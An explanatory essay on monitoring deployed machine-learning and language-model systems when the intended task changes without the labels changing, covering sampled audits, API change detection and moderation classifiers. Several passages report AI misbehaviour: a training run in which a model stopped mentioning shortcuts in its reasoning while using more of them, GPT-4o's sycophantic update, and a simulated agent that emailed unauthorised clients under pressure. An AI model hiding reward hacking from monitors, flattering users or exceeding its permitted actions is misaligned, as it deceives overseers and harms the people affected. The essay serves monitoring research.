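In one example, a coding agent must update a particular service through an alias. The alias leads to the intended service in one run and to a different service in another. The program, the inputs and every response the agent receives are identical in both runs. A monitor that reads only this record must therefore judge both runs the same way, and will be wrong about one of them.

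The proof takes a single step and would work for any fact the record does not settle. Its practical importance depends on whether such pairs of runs can occur, which Li and colleagues say must be established for each deployment. Their standard of certification is also very strict, because the monitor must be right about every run the assumptions allow. Even one rare pair makes that impossible, though the monitor might still be right nearly all the time.

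Li and colleagues concede that outside information can solve the problem. For example, authenticated information about where the alias leads would make it possible to tell the two runs apart. Extra information is sufficient if and only if any two runs with the same record and the same extra information also have the same correct verdict. For narrower kinds of drift, they accept that reference labels, sampling designs and assumptions about distributions can support useful statistical guarantees. They list content triage, which is close to the filter's task, among the jobs that people can audit by checking samples.

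In this example the system departs from a fixed goal, whereas the platform's managers change the goal while the filter stays the same. Li and colleagues treat an authorised revision as a new reference and measure later drift against it. Their argument also applies to two hypothetical platforms with identical posts, predictions and labels, only one of which has changed its policy. A monitor that uses only these data cannot be right about both. They do not work through this case, but they list as an open question whether an authorised revision takes effect once a system is running.

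The paper's title calls human judgement ineliminable, but the proof shows only that information from outside the record is needed. A machine could supply that information, as it could with the alias. The need for human judgement comes from a separate premise, that people or institutions should keep the authority to set the goals of systems meant to serve them.

### One alarm with several explanations

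If the managers do rewrite the guideline, reviewers start forbidding the advertisements and a detector can raise an alarm. But other events could produce the same record. Perhaps the policy has always forbidden banned substances, and the manufacturer has just started putting one in its diet pills. If reviewers find out immediately, they will forbid the same 3% of posts from the same day. New reviewers who misread the guideline could do the same. Since the posts, predictions and labels are identical in all three cases, no detector can tell them apart.

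Barboza, Barddal and colleagues classify drifts by cause for this reason (*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, 2026). They use "target drift" for a change in the mechanism that produces the label from its direct causes, which would include a new policy. A new ingredient is a change in an unobserved cause of the label, while the rule stays the same. Barboza and colleagues point out that drifts with different causes can look the same in P(X, Y) and still require different responses.

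The cause determines what the platform should do with old data. If the manufacturer changed the pills, last year's labels were right for last year's advertisements, and they may become right again if the ingredient disappears. If the managers changed the policy, the old labels are wrong even for old advertisements that are still online. The new policy may also cover kinds of posts that have not appeared since the change, which somebody could learn by reading the guideline but not from the alarm. If the reviewers made a mistake, the platform should correct the new labels and leave the filter alone.

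### Changed definitions in medicine and moderation

In 2017, the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered the blood pressure threshold for hypertension from 140/90 to 130/80. In measurements from 2011 to 2014, 31.9% of US adults had hypertension under the old definition and 45.6% under the new one. The change therefore gave about one adult in seven a different correct label for the same blood pressure.

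If a model's errors were evenly spread, a change of this size would raise its error rate from 10% to 21%. The real increase would probably be smaller, because the model was most likely to be wrong about people just below the old threshold, and some of those wrong predictions would be correct under the new definition.

Recorded diagnoses barely changed in response to the new guidelines. Sekkarie, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Prevalence of Self-Reported Hypertension and Antihypertensive Medication Use Among Adults*, analysed telephone surveys of about 400,000 US adults in each of three years. The share who said a health professional had ever told them they had high blood pressure was 30.1% in 2017, 30.0% in 2019 and 30.1% in 2021. They suggest several reasons: new guidelines take time to spread, some rival guidelines and clinical performance measures still used 140/90, and people may have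 seen doctors less during the pandemic.

This resembles a change of intention that never reaches the labels. A health system that adopted the lower threshold but monitored its model against diagnoses like these would have seen no change in the overall rate. But many doctors may have disagreed with the new definition rather than failed to apply it. *Variation in hypertension clinical practice guidelines* found that 44 of 46 guidelines with a numerical threshold used 140/90. Whether the diagnoses were out of date therefore depends on whose definition the model is supposed to follow. The disagreement has lasted, since the American guideline that replaced the 2017 one in 2025 kept its blood pressure categories, according to *Trends in the hypertension care cascade under dual guideline criteria in Peru*.

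Sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, has several definitions in use. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) scored a widely used model's predictions for 198,494 hospital visits in 2024 against three of them. The last column gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how often warnings are correct across thresholds.

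| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 |

The hospitals had trained the model on Sepsis-3. If they had then decided they cared about SEP-1 instead, the model would have improved on one measure but lost precision, although part of that loss reflects the smaller number of cases. Dutta and colleagues also calculated performance for each week and found no drift. Such a weekly check would not reveal that the hospitals had changed their minds about the definition if they kept calculating performance with the old one.

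Content rules can change just as abruptly. In January 2025, Meta rewrote its hateful conduct rules for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Schneider (2025) compared the old and new texts in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*. For example, the new rules explicitly permit allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation, and no longer prohibit claims that some people are responsible for Covid-19.

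The number of posts affected is harder to establish. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Meta acted on 3.4 million Facebook posts for hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, the fewest since 2018. But Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) explain that the company had also started requiring more confidence before removing a post and relying more on user reports for less severe violations. The fall therefore reflects changes in both the rules and how strictly Meta enforces them.

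According to The Independent, the published rules also only summarise the far more detailed rules that Meta's moderators enforce. A company with two such documents can change one without the other, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has.

### Is it drift or a faulty specification?

Some people would call an outdated guideline a specification error, not drift. The detector compares distributions, and these have not changed, so it has worked correctly. The platform just needs to update the guideline.

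*Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (Lamaakal, 2026) develops a method for cases where the new rule is already written down. Suppose a bank lowers its threshold for suspicious transactions from 5,000 to 3,000. Only transactions between those amounts need new labels, and a program can find them by comparing the two rules. The bank doesn't need to wait for prediction errors to reveal a change it already knows about. In tests, the method reprocessed 14.7% of past records and took 179 seconds per update, compared with 993 seconds for relabelling everything and retraining from scratch.

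This is a better response than drift detection when the system receives the new rule, as Lamaakal assumes it does. But the managers may have announced their decision in a meeting, or changed their minds gradually without writing anything down. Even a precise, published rule can leave the labels unchanged, as the hypertension surveys suggest.

Whether the problem counts as drift depends on whether Y means the answer that people want or the recorded label. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) counts it as real drift when people decide that what they considered one disease is two, because the labels change while the data may stay the same. Under either meaning, the filter makes 124 errors a day by the new policy. Using the wrong term matters less than treating a lack of alarms as evidence that the filter still does what the managers want.

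### Traces outside the labels

A stronger objection is that, in practice, a change of intention usually changes some of the record. If the platform announces a ban on crash-diet advertisements, advertisers may reword them, users may report them and staff may overrule the filter. The proof then no longer applies, and a detector that monitors these data could detect a change.

The real cases provide weak support for this. Among US adults with diagnosed hypertension, the share taking medication rose from 59.8% in 2017 to 62.9% in 2021, and Sekkarie and colleagues note that experts had expected the new guideline to increase treatment. But the share was still 59.6% in 2019, so the whole rise came at least two years after the guideline, when the pandemic was also affecting medical care. At Meta, appeals and restored posts both fell in the first quarter after the rules changed. That evidence is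 also ambiguous, because a company that removes fewer posts should expect fewer appeals even if its rules stay the same.

Traces can also be small. Suppose the platform normally receives 20 user reports a day, and users start reporting one in 20 of the 27 forbidden advertisements that the filter leaves up each day. This adds about 1.35 reports a day, while the daily total has a standard deviation of about 4.5. The increase would take about 100 days to reach three standard errors. If the platform already counted reports about diet advertisements separately, and normally received one a week, it would see the increase in the first week, when it would receive about ten.

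Users and staff can react only to a policy they know about. If the managers tell nobody, reviewers keep following the old guideline and there may be no unusual reports or overrides. Even if reports clearly rose, the cause would be uncertain, since a news story about diet pills could also raise them.

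## Language models and agents in use

The filter gives one of two answers, and a label shows whether it was right. Many systems now write free text or carry out tasks instead. *TRACE* (Zuniga, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) lists three requirements of classical drift detection: a single model with a single output, a continuous stream of true labels, and constant monitoring of the error rate. A deployed language model may meet none of them.

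Suppose the platform replaces its filter with a language model rented from an outside provider. The model decides whether to allow each post and writes a short explanation to the person who posted it. Reviewers can still label the decisions, but the explanations are harder to label because several with different wording may be equally good, and another may read just as well but cite a rule that does not exist.

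The provider can also replace the model. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, warn that a provider's update can silently change behaviour across every prompt in an application. Several results in earlier sections relied on a fixed filter's predictions changing only when the posts do. That assumption no longer holds when somebody else controls the model.

### Substitutes for the error rate

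Companies can monitor other signals instead. A detector such as ADWIN can run on numbers from any of them, but an alarm means something different for each signal.

| Signal | What it measures | If the system changes but the aim does not | If the aim changes but the system does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| User ratings | Whether users liked an answer | Ratings move if users notice and care | No change, unless users know the new aim and share it |
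| Scores from a judging model | How well an answer fits written grading instructions | Scores move if the instructions cover what changed | No change until somebody rewrites the instructions |
| Fixed test prompts | Answers to the same questions over time | Answers change if the prompts cover what changed | No change |
| Logs of an agent's actions | What the agent looked up and did | New kinds of action appear | No change |

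A judging model is a second language model that grades the first one's answers. It costs less than human reviewers, but its provider may replace it too, and then the scores can change even if the answers are as good as before. Regrading a few stored answers would reveal such a change in the judge.

Logs matter most for agents, which are language models that use tools such as databases and email to carry out a task. Badagi and colleagues point out that an agent can reach a correct answer by an incorrect path, so checking only the answer can be falsely reassuring.

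### The same questions every day

Suppose the platform sends the same 200 posts to the model every day and compares its decisions with stored answers, and 180 normally match. Because the posts never change, virtual drift cannot affect the number of matches. If that number changes by more than the model's randomness usually causes, the model or its instructions must have changed.

The platform should compare individual decisions as well as the total, because a new model could get a different 20 posts wrong and still score 180, much as the errors moved in the betting example.

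Suppose the managers forbid crash-diet advertisements, which make up six of the 200 test posts, and nobody tells the people who maintain the test. The posts, the model and the stored answers stay the same, so the score stays at 180. If the model's errors are spread evenly across the posts, only about 175 of its decisions are right under the new policy. As the previous section proved, a detector cannot reveal a change in intention that leaves its record unchanged, so this test cannot reveal the change in policy.

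Correcting the model can lower its test score. If somebody adds the new rule to the model's instructions but doesn't update the stored answers, the model forbids most of the six advertisements and the score falls to about 175. A platform that treats every drop in the score as a fault might then remove the new rule.

### Models that change without notice

Fixed prompts are a good way to find out whether a provider has changed its model. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) trace this work to a 2022 study by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, who tested machine-learning services other than language models and found significant shifts in a third of them. In 2023, the same researchers published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?*, which compared known versions of ChatGPT on benchmarks. Customers often first need to find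 out whether there is a new version at all.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a case from March 2023, when developers reported that GPT-4 was following instructions differently and writing code in a different style, although OpenAI had announced no update. According to Bajaj, the reports appeared on a developer forum about 168 hours after the change began, and no monitoring alert had gone off. The delay is hard to verify because nobody announced when the change took place.

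Running a large benchmark every day would catch many such changes, but one project that did this for five language models stopped after 40 days because of the cost. Chauvin and colleagues therefore developed B3IT, which checks only the first word or so of each answer and uses prompts chosen for their sensitivity.

A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score and picks one at random, with a setting called temperature controlling how strongly it favours high scores. If only two tokens are in contention and the first leads by a gap g, the model picks the first with probability

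p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/τ))

where τ is the temperature. When the two are tied, p is ½ at any temperature. If a small update to the model raises g from 0 to 0.01, p rises only to 50.25% at a temperature of 1, but to 99.995% at a temperature of 0.001. A prompt with a clear winner is useless for this purpose, because at a low temperature the model gives the same answer before and after the update.

B3IT looks for tied prompts by trial and error:

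1. It sends many short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature, and keeps those that produce more than one answer.
2. It collects 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a reference.
3. At each later check, it sends the five prompts three times each and averages the total variation distance between the new answers and the reference.

Rounding and small variations in how servers process requests make exact ties common in practice, though in theory they should almost never occur. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one tied prompt for 78% of the 131 commercial services they tried.

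Suppose a check sends five prompts three times each, and each prompt has two equally likely answers. An unchanged model gives the same answer all three times with probability ¼ on any one prompt, and on all five prompts in about one check in 1,000. If an update has broken all five ties, the answers to each prompt match at every check. Fifteen very short requests are therefore enough to detect the update, but an hourly check that used only this rule would raise a false alarm about every six weeks.

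B3IT, which reads only a model's answers, detected deliberate changes to nine small open models with an AUC of 0.9. Hourly checks at that level would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. For the same cost, the best competing method that also reads only the answers reached an AUC of 0.61. B3IT's AUC was still 0.87 when the change was a single step of further training.

Chauvin and colleagues then checked 53 commercial services daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One provider, Together AI, confirmed in its public changelog that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different one. The causes of the other seven changes are less certain. All 53 were services for which B3IT had found tied prompts, so eight in 53 is only a rough guide to how often models change.

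Other methods need more access. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), by some of the same researchers, uses the probabilities behind each token and can also detect a single training step, but these probabilities were available from only 23% of the services it could reach through the gateway OpenRouter. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares a service with a trusted copy of the model on the customer's own computer, which requires a model with public weights. Its test avoids recognisable patterns of queries because a dishonest provider could send test queries to the genuine model and ordinary ones to a cheaper substitute. B3IT's odd one-token prompts would probably be easier to spot. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a low-cost test for relays, which pass customers' requests to a model and could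 substitute another.

Faults that affect only some requests are harder to find. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded its Claude models for weeks before anyone detected them, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. At that rate, a fault would affect on average only 2.4 of B3IT's 15 requests, compared with 32 of the platform's 200 test posts.

An alarm from B3IT also doesn't show whether the new model is worse. A single training step may make no difference to the platform. The platform could sensibly run the cheap B3IT check every hour and the 200 test posts whenever B3IT raises an alarm.

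### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company can misjudge a change to its own model. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's checks did not stop the release.

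OpenAI trains its models partly by rating their answers and adjusting the models to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. One update added a rating based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main rating, which had kept sycophancy in check.

Before the release, tests on stored prompts generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. None of its release tests measured sycophancy specifically.

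The GPT‑4o update reached all users on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

The model's behaviour changed and users' ratings diverged from OpenAI's aim, which had stayed the same: its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The trial with users was a particularly weak check because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same signal that the update had trained the model to improve. A detector that reacts to changes in both directions, such as ADWIN, might have raised an alarm if approval rose, but staff would probably have taken it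 as good news.

OpenAI gives no figures for the ratings or tests, so outsiders cannot tell how strong the favourable evidence was. Test prompts for sycophancy could have caught the problem, and OpenAI said it would add such tests to its release process.

Bajaj calls a failure "evaluation-blind" if every measure in use stays within its normal range. The blindness is incidental if an available measure would reveal the failure but nobody is using it, and structural if no calculation from the available signals could reveal it. The blindness was incidental in the GPT-4o failure, but it is structural in the case of the managers' unrecorded decision to forbid crash-diet advertisements.

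Bajaj also collected 36 public incidents involving AI and other automated systems and classed 53% as silent, meaning people discovered them through audits, complaints or manual reviews. The figure is not an estimate for deployed systems in general, because the incidents came from sources such as court documents and regulatory filings and exclude failures that nobody has discovered.

### Shortcuts that a model stopped mentioning

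Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of misconduct. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a high score without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the written reasoning too.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during the run, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

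If the signs in the solutions are a fair count of shortcuts, these percentages work out as follows for every 100 shortcuts at the start.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |

The problem had grown by a quarter, but anyone who counted the telltale terms would have concluded that it had more than halved. Openly mentioned shortcuts fell by only about 10%, which suggests that the model often still mentioned a shortcut but used fewer of those terms.

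In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, but this compares only two runs, and the first was small and not part of any production model.

Google's goal of reducing shortcuts did not change in this case either. As with the thumbs-up clicks, training on a signal made it less useful for monitoring. A company that wants to rely on a signal should keep it out of training where possible.

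### What an agent looks up and what it does

An agent's action log can show a change that is not visible in its finished work. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, simulated a small Hong Kong asset manager whose agent had to email quarterly results to clients. The agent was allowed to email only current clients who were professional investors and had agreed to receive marketing. In the database used for the main comparison, 14 of 415 contacts qualified.

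A simulated manager then complained that the agent had reached too few people. One message read, "I need a serious number by end of day." None of the messages gave the agent permission to write to anyone else. Voroshilov recorded the agent's searches of the database and the emails it sent. A search counted as too wide if it left out any of the three conditions.

| Authorised group stated in the agent's instructions? | Messages from the manager | Runs with searches that were too wide | Runs that contacted outsiders |
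|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3 | 15 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Yes | 6 | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| No | 6 | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| No, but with four added controls | 6 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

With three messages and clear instructions, checking only the emails would have revealed a problem in two of the 15 runs, while the searches showed one in all 15. The searches therefore give an early warning but are a poor predictor of what the agent will do, since in 13 runs it looked at the wider list and did nothing further with it. Whether looking is harmless depends on the rules, and Voroshilov leaves open whether retrieving personal data for a marketing list is already an unlawful use of it.

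Reading the emails one by one would not have helped either, because each was well written and had the right figures. The only fault was that each went to the wrong person.

The difference between two runs and four could easily be chance, but the difference between four and 13 is probably not. When the instructions said only that the agent helped with client communications and reporting, it wrote to as many as 220 people in one run. Of these, 131 (60%) had not demonstrably consented. Voroshilov gives 94%, which matches the share of recipients who were outside the authorised group for any reason.

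The four controls were a written purpose, a limit on what the agent could retrieve, a log comparing authorised with actual recipients, and a check before each email. With only the log and the final check, the agent tried to email outsiders between 2 and 12 times per run. The check blocked every attempt, but in two runs the agent ended up reaching no one. Telling the agent whom it may contact seems better than relying on stopping it at the last moment.

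The firm, its data and the manager's messages were all artificial, and nearly all runs used one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Voroshilov, who developed the controls, also has a commercial interest in advising Hong Kong firms on AI governance. The experiment is good evidence that this failure can happen, but not evidence of how often it happens in real firms.

Logs may also help locate a fault. Zuniga and colleagues made 1,918 logs of simulated household tasks, each with one artificial disturbance, and trained programs to trace it. The programs identified the affected part of the system with an F1 score of about 0.70 and the person or machine responsible with about 0.85, but the exact cause with only 0.49. One kind of disturbance was a new rule introduced mid-task, such as a ban on opening the fridge. The log listed the rules in force at each step, so the programs could use the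 new rule as evidence.

A real log contains a new rule only if somebody enters it. Voroshilov could call the wider searches drift because the experiment fixed the authorised group in advance. If the firm's partners had decided to include former clients, searches that included them would have been correct. If the partners had agreed in a meeting to stop emailing results, and an agent had kept emailing the same 14 clients, its log would have shown no sign of a problem.

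## Checks that can reveal a moved target

Detectors that use only posts, predictions and labels cannot find the managers' unrecorded ban on crash-diet advertisements. To find it, the platform has to collect information that depends on what the managers want now, most directly by asking them about particular posts.

### Auditing a random sample

An audit is a fresh human judgement of a random sample of cases under the current definition of the task. For the filter, it could work like this:

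1. Each day, a program draws 20 posts at random from the 1,000 that reviewers have labelled.
2. Somebody with authority over the policy decides whether the platform should allow each post, without seeing the recorded label or the filter's prediction.
3. The program records 1 if this decision differs from the recorded label and 0 if it matches.
4. A detector such as ADWIN monitors the resulting stream.

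The auditor's authority matters more than their skill. Even an excellent reviewer who follows the old guideline would allow the advertisements again, so the audit would find nothing.

Disagreement rises when the intention changes but the labels do not, and also when new reviewers misread the guideline. These are the two cases in which automatic retraining teaches the filter the wrong policy. You cannot tell them apart from the disagreement rate alone, but the auditor can look at the disputed posts and explain each decision.

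How many posts does this take? Suppose auditors and reviewers normally disagree on 2% of posts. A ban that reverses the right answer for 3% of posts raises this to almost 5%. For a single test with a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting the change (its power), the number of cases is approximately

n = ( (2.33·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.28·√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) )²

where p₀ and p₁ are the old and new rates of disagreement. The constant 2.33 comes from the 1% and 1.28 from the 90%. For a rise from 2% to 5%, n is about 410. The platform would expect about eight disagreements without a change and 20 with one, and would raise an alarm at 16. (Exact binomial probabilities give this test a power of 87%, slightly below the target.)

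Rarer changes cost far more to detect.

| Disagreement rises from 2% to | Posts needed | Time at 20 posts a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 410 | three weeks |
| 3% | 2,960 | five months |
| 2.5% | 11,100 | a year and a half |
| 2.1% | 260,000 | over 35 years |

At three minutes each, 20 posts take an hour a day. A large platform can spare that time, but it has to come from someone who helps decide the policy.

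The number of posts needed also depends on how often people disagree for ordinary reasons. If auditors and reviewers normally differ on 10% of posts, the same ban raises disagreement only to 12.4%, and the test needs about 2,180 posts instead of 410. The test would also need more posts if auditors saw the recorded labels. If this halved the disagreement rates to 1% and 2.5%, as in the earlier example of reviewers who could see the filter's answer, the test would need about 830 posts.

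For rare topics, sampling by topic requires far fewer audited posts. Suppose the platform sorts its posts into 100 topics, has an auditor judge three from each, and raises an alarm if the auditor rejects all three labels in any topic. This takes 300 posts, or 15 days. If normal disagreement is 2% in every topic, the chance of a false alarm is below 0.1%, and the audit has a 94% chance of catching a complete reversal in one topic, even if that topic makes up only one post in 1,000. But in a contentious topic, where people normally disagree 30% of the time, the auditor will reject all three labels by chance in about 3% of rounds.

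These figures are for a single test. A platform that repeated the 410-post test every three weeks would have about a 16% chance of at least one false alarm a year. ADWIN accounts for repeated testing, but it has to estimate the normal rate from the same stream, so it generally needs more cases than a test planned in advance.

A detector also uses the first data it receives as its baseline. If the managers changed their minds before the audits began, disagreement would be high from the first day and would not rise. Somebody should therefore read the first few weeks' disagreements one by one, whatever the detector reports.

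### Dated definitions

A platform can also test the rules themselves by keeping a fixed set of, say, 500 posts and having people judge them again whenever the rules change. It stores each answer with the version of the rules used. If crash-diet advertisements make up 3% of the set and the new rules treat them differently, about 15 answers will change.

This shows which old labels the platform should correct before retraining. It also lets the platform score an old filter under the new rules and a new filter under the old ones. In the earlier example of 200 test posts, adding the ban to a language model's instructions lowered its score because the stored answers were out of date. If each answer had been marked with its date, the platform could have seen that the rule had changed and the model had not become worse.

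OpenAI ran into this problem when it tested new moderation models on a data set it had released in 2022. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that OpenAI used its internal policies for the test but adapted one to account for later changes. Without such an adjustment, a model could lose marks for following the current policy.

People's answers also vary when the rules stay the same. If 2% of answers change on a second reading, about ten of the 500 will change for this reason alone. Having the same people judge some posts again under the old version of the rules would measure this variation.

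A fixed set also goes out of date because it contains nothing that people began posting after it was created. It may also miss rare topics, since a random set of 500 posts has only a 39% chance of including a topic that makes up one post in 1,000.

More importantly, nobody starts the process until there is a new version of the rules, and the managers who banned the advertisements in a meeting never produced one. A simple precaution is to keep a register that lists each policy decision, its date and the guideline version that puts it into effect. Decisions without a version are then easy to spot. Companies may need persuading to keep such a register. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on monitoring, reports that engineers often document even their monitoring rules only in Slack conversations or personal notes.

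### Classifiers that read the policy

Some classifiers take the policy as an input, so changing its text can change their decisions without new labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two such models. The user supplies a policy and a piece of content, and the model returns a decision and its reasoning. A traditional classifier doesn't take the policy as an input, so its owner has to retrain it when the rules change.

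OpenAI developed the method for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts. When OpenAI launches a new model, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. Safety Reasoner can apply each revision sooner than OpenAI could retrain a classifier. In some launches, however, safety reasoning took up to 16% of all computing power.

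The table shows how well these models and two general-purpose ones did. In the first test, each model received several policies at once, and an answer counted only if it was right under all of them. ToxicChat is a public set of messages that users sent to a chatbot.

| Model | Right under every policy | F1, 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
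| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The figures in the first column are less bad than they look. If there were five policies and errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right 46% of the time. With ten policies, it would have to be right 93% of the time on each to get all ten right equally often. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so the accuracy on any one of them is unknown. These results are from October 2025, and newer models would probably do better.

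More seriously, none of these tests changed a policy and measured whether the model's answers changed with it. A platform would be relying on the model to follow such changes, and good accuracy under a fixed policy does not prove that it can. For example, the model might have learned what platforms usually forbid and give too little weight to an unusual rule.

OpenAI acknowledges that its policy-reading models can be less accurate than a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels, and that they are too slow and expensive to run on everything. It therefore uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content Safety Reasoner should examine in areas such as biology and self-harm. This could bring back the original problem. If the platform's fast classifier had learned that diet advertisements were harmless, it might never pass them to the policy-reading model, and the new policy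 would not affect them.

A platform that keeps its ordinary filter could still use such a model as an extra check. Suppose the model reads the current policy, classifies all 1,000 labelled posts each day, and normally disagrees with the reviewers on 8% of them. The ban would raise this to about 10.5%. By the formula above, the platform could detect the rise with about 1,650 posts, in less than two days instead of three weeks. It could then discover that reviewers had not caught up with a new guideline. But if nobody had written the ban down, the model would keep applying the old policy, no matter how many posts it classified.

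The model's written reasoning also needs checking. OpenAI warns that it can contain made-up content, including statements that do not match the supplied policy, so an explanation that mentions the right rule is not proof that the model applied it.

### Appeals, overrides and complaints

Appeals and complaints cost less than audits because users choose the cases, but this also makes their coverage uneven. People whose posts the platform removes have a reason to appeal, while advertisers whose posts stay up do not. Appeals are therefore more useful when managers relax a rule than when they tighten one.

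For example, suppose the managers decide to allow a kind of post that the filter still removes, and tell users about the change. If appeals normally average six a day and rise to ten, the increase reaches three standard errors within four days. But the staff who decide the appeals must also know about the new policy. If they use the old guideline, they will reject the extra appeals, and the platform may conclude that the filter was right.

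Overrides by staff can be more informative, especially if staff record a reason. An override by a policy manager is in effect an audit of one post. But staff mostly look at difficult or prominent cases, so the number of overrides can't be used to estimate the filter's overall error rate.

Solozobov also lists rejection rates and the volume of manual reviews as signs that a decision system may be getting worse, but notes that a gradual change can stay within what a company tolerates. Like user reports, these measures reflect a new intention only if somebody acts on it.

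Asking users directly does not solve the problem. A workshop participant quoted in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) warned that people tend to ignore automated surveys, or answer them only when unhappy. A platform would do better to use complaints to decide which topics to audit first, and to estimate how common the problem is from a random sample.

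### What companies monitor

Few published monitoring methods include any of these checks. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 sources, including 39 websites for monitoring tools. Only two of the sources monitor concept drift, the review's term for real drift. One, CDSeer, relies on experts to label a few cases.

That figure somewhat understates what companies can detect, because many more sources track predictive performance, which often falls when the concept changes. But performance is measured against recorded outcomes, so it has the same weakness as the filter's error rate. Few of the sources use human feedback as an input.

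The review divides a deployed system into five layers, from data preparation to the business that uses the results. None of the sources covers all five, and only eight cover four. Evidence that the methods work is also limited. Of the 78 sources that present a method or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation, and only nine report a test in a live system.

Naveed and colleagues list 19 challenges in monitoring. The most common are finding which component caused a fault, reported by 31 sources, and gaps in skills and organisation, reported by 30. The list does not include a change in what people want from the system. Gaps in skills and organisation come close, since they include unclear responsibilities, and an outdated guideline often means that nobody was responsible for updating it.

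Leest and colleagues found a similar pattern in research, where most approaches use only the inputs, predictions and, where available, labels. They distinguish verification, which checks whether conditions still match the assumptions made during development, from validation, which checks whether the model achieves its intended goals in practice. Most of the detectors in earlier sections perform verification. An audit is closer to validation, but it also checks whether the stated goals are still the right ones.

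### What official texts ask for

Rao and colleagues' report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It describes difficulties and sets no requirements. One of its six categories of monitoring covers whether a system continues "to work as intended", which treats the intention as settled. Workshop participants complained about missing ground truth and a lack of trusted guidelines, and some were unsure what to measure. One participant asked how to keep documentation up to date, which is the practical problem behind the outdated guideline.

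Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetimes. A model that scores borrowers would normally count as high-risk, but a filter for forbidden posts probably would not. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires providers to base this monitoring on a written plan and include the plan in their technical documentation. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template.

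When the duty begins is less clear. The amendment postpones the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. But Digital Policy Alert, which tracks legislation, lists the monitoring duty as applying to AI in certain regulated products since 2 August 2026. These dates are hard to reconcile because the postponed provisions include the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk.

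A provider could include an audit under the current definition in its plan, but Article 72 does not specifically require one. The Commission's template would be a good place to ask who has authority over the definition and when that person last checked it against the labels.

The US Food and Drug Administration lets a medical device manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes planned changes to the device's software and how the manufacturer will test them. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This helps with changes that the manufacturer foresees, but it does not reveal when a hospital starts using a different definition of sepsis.

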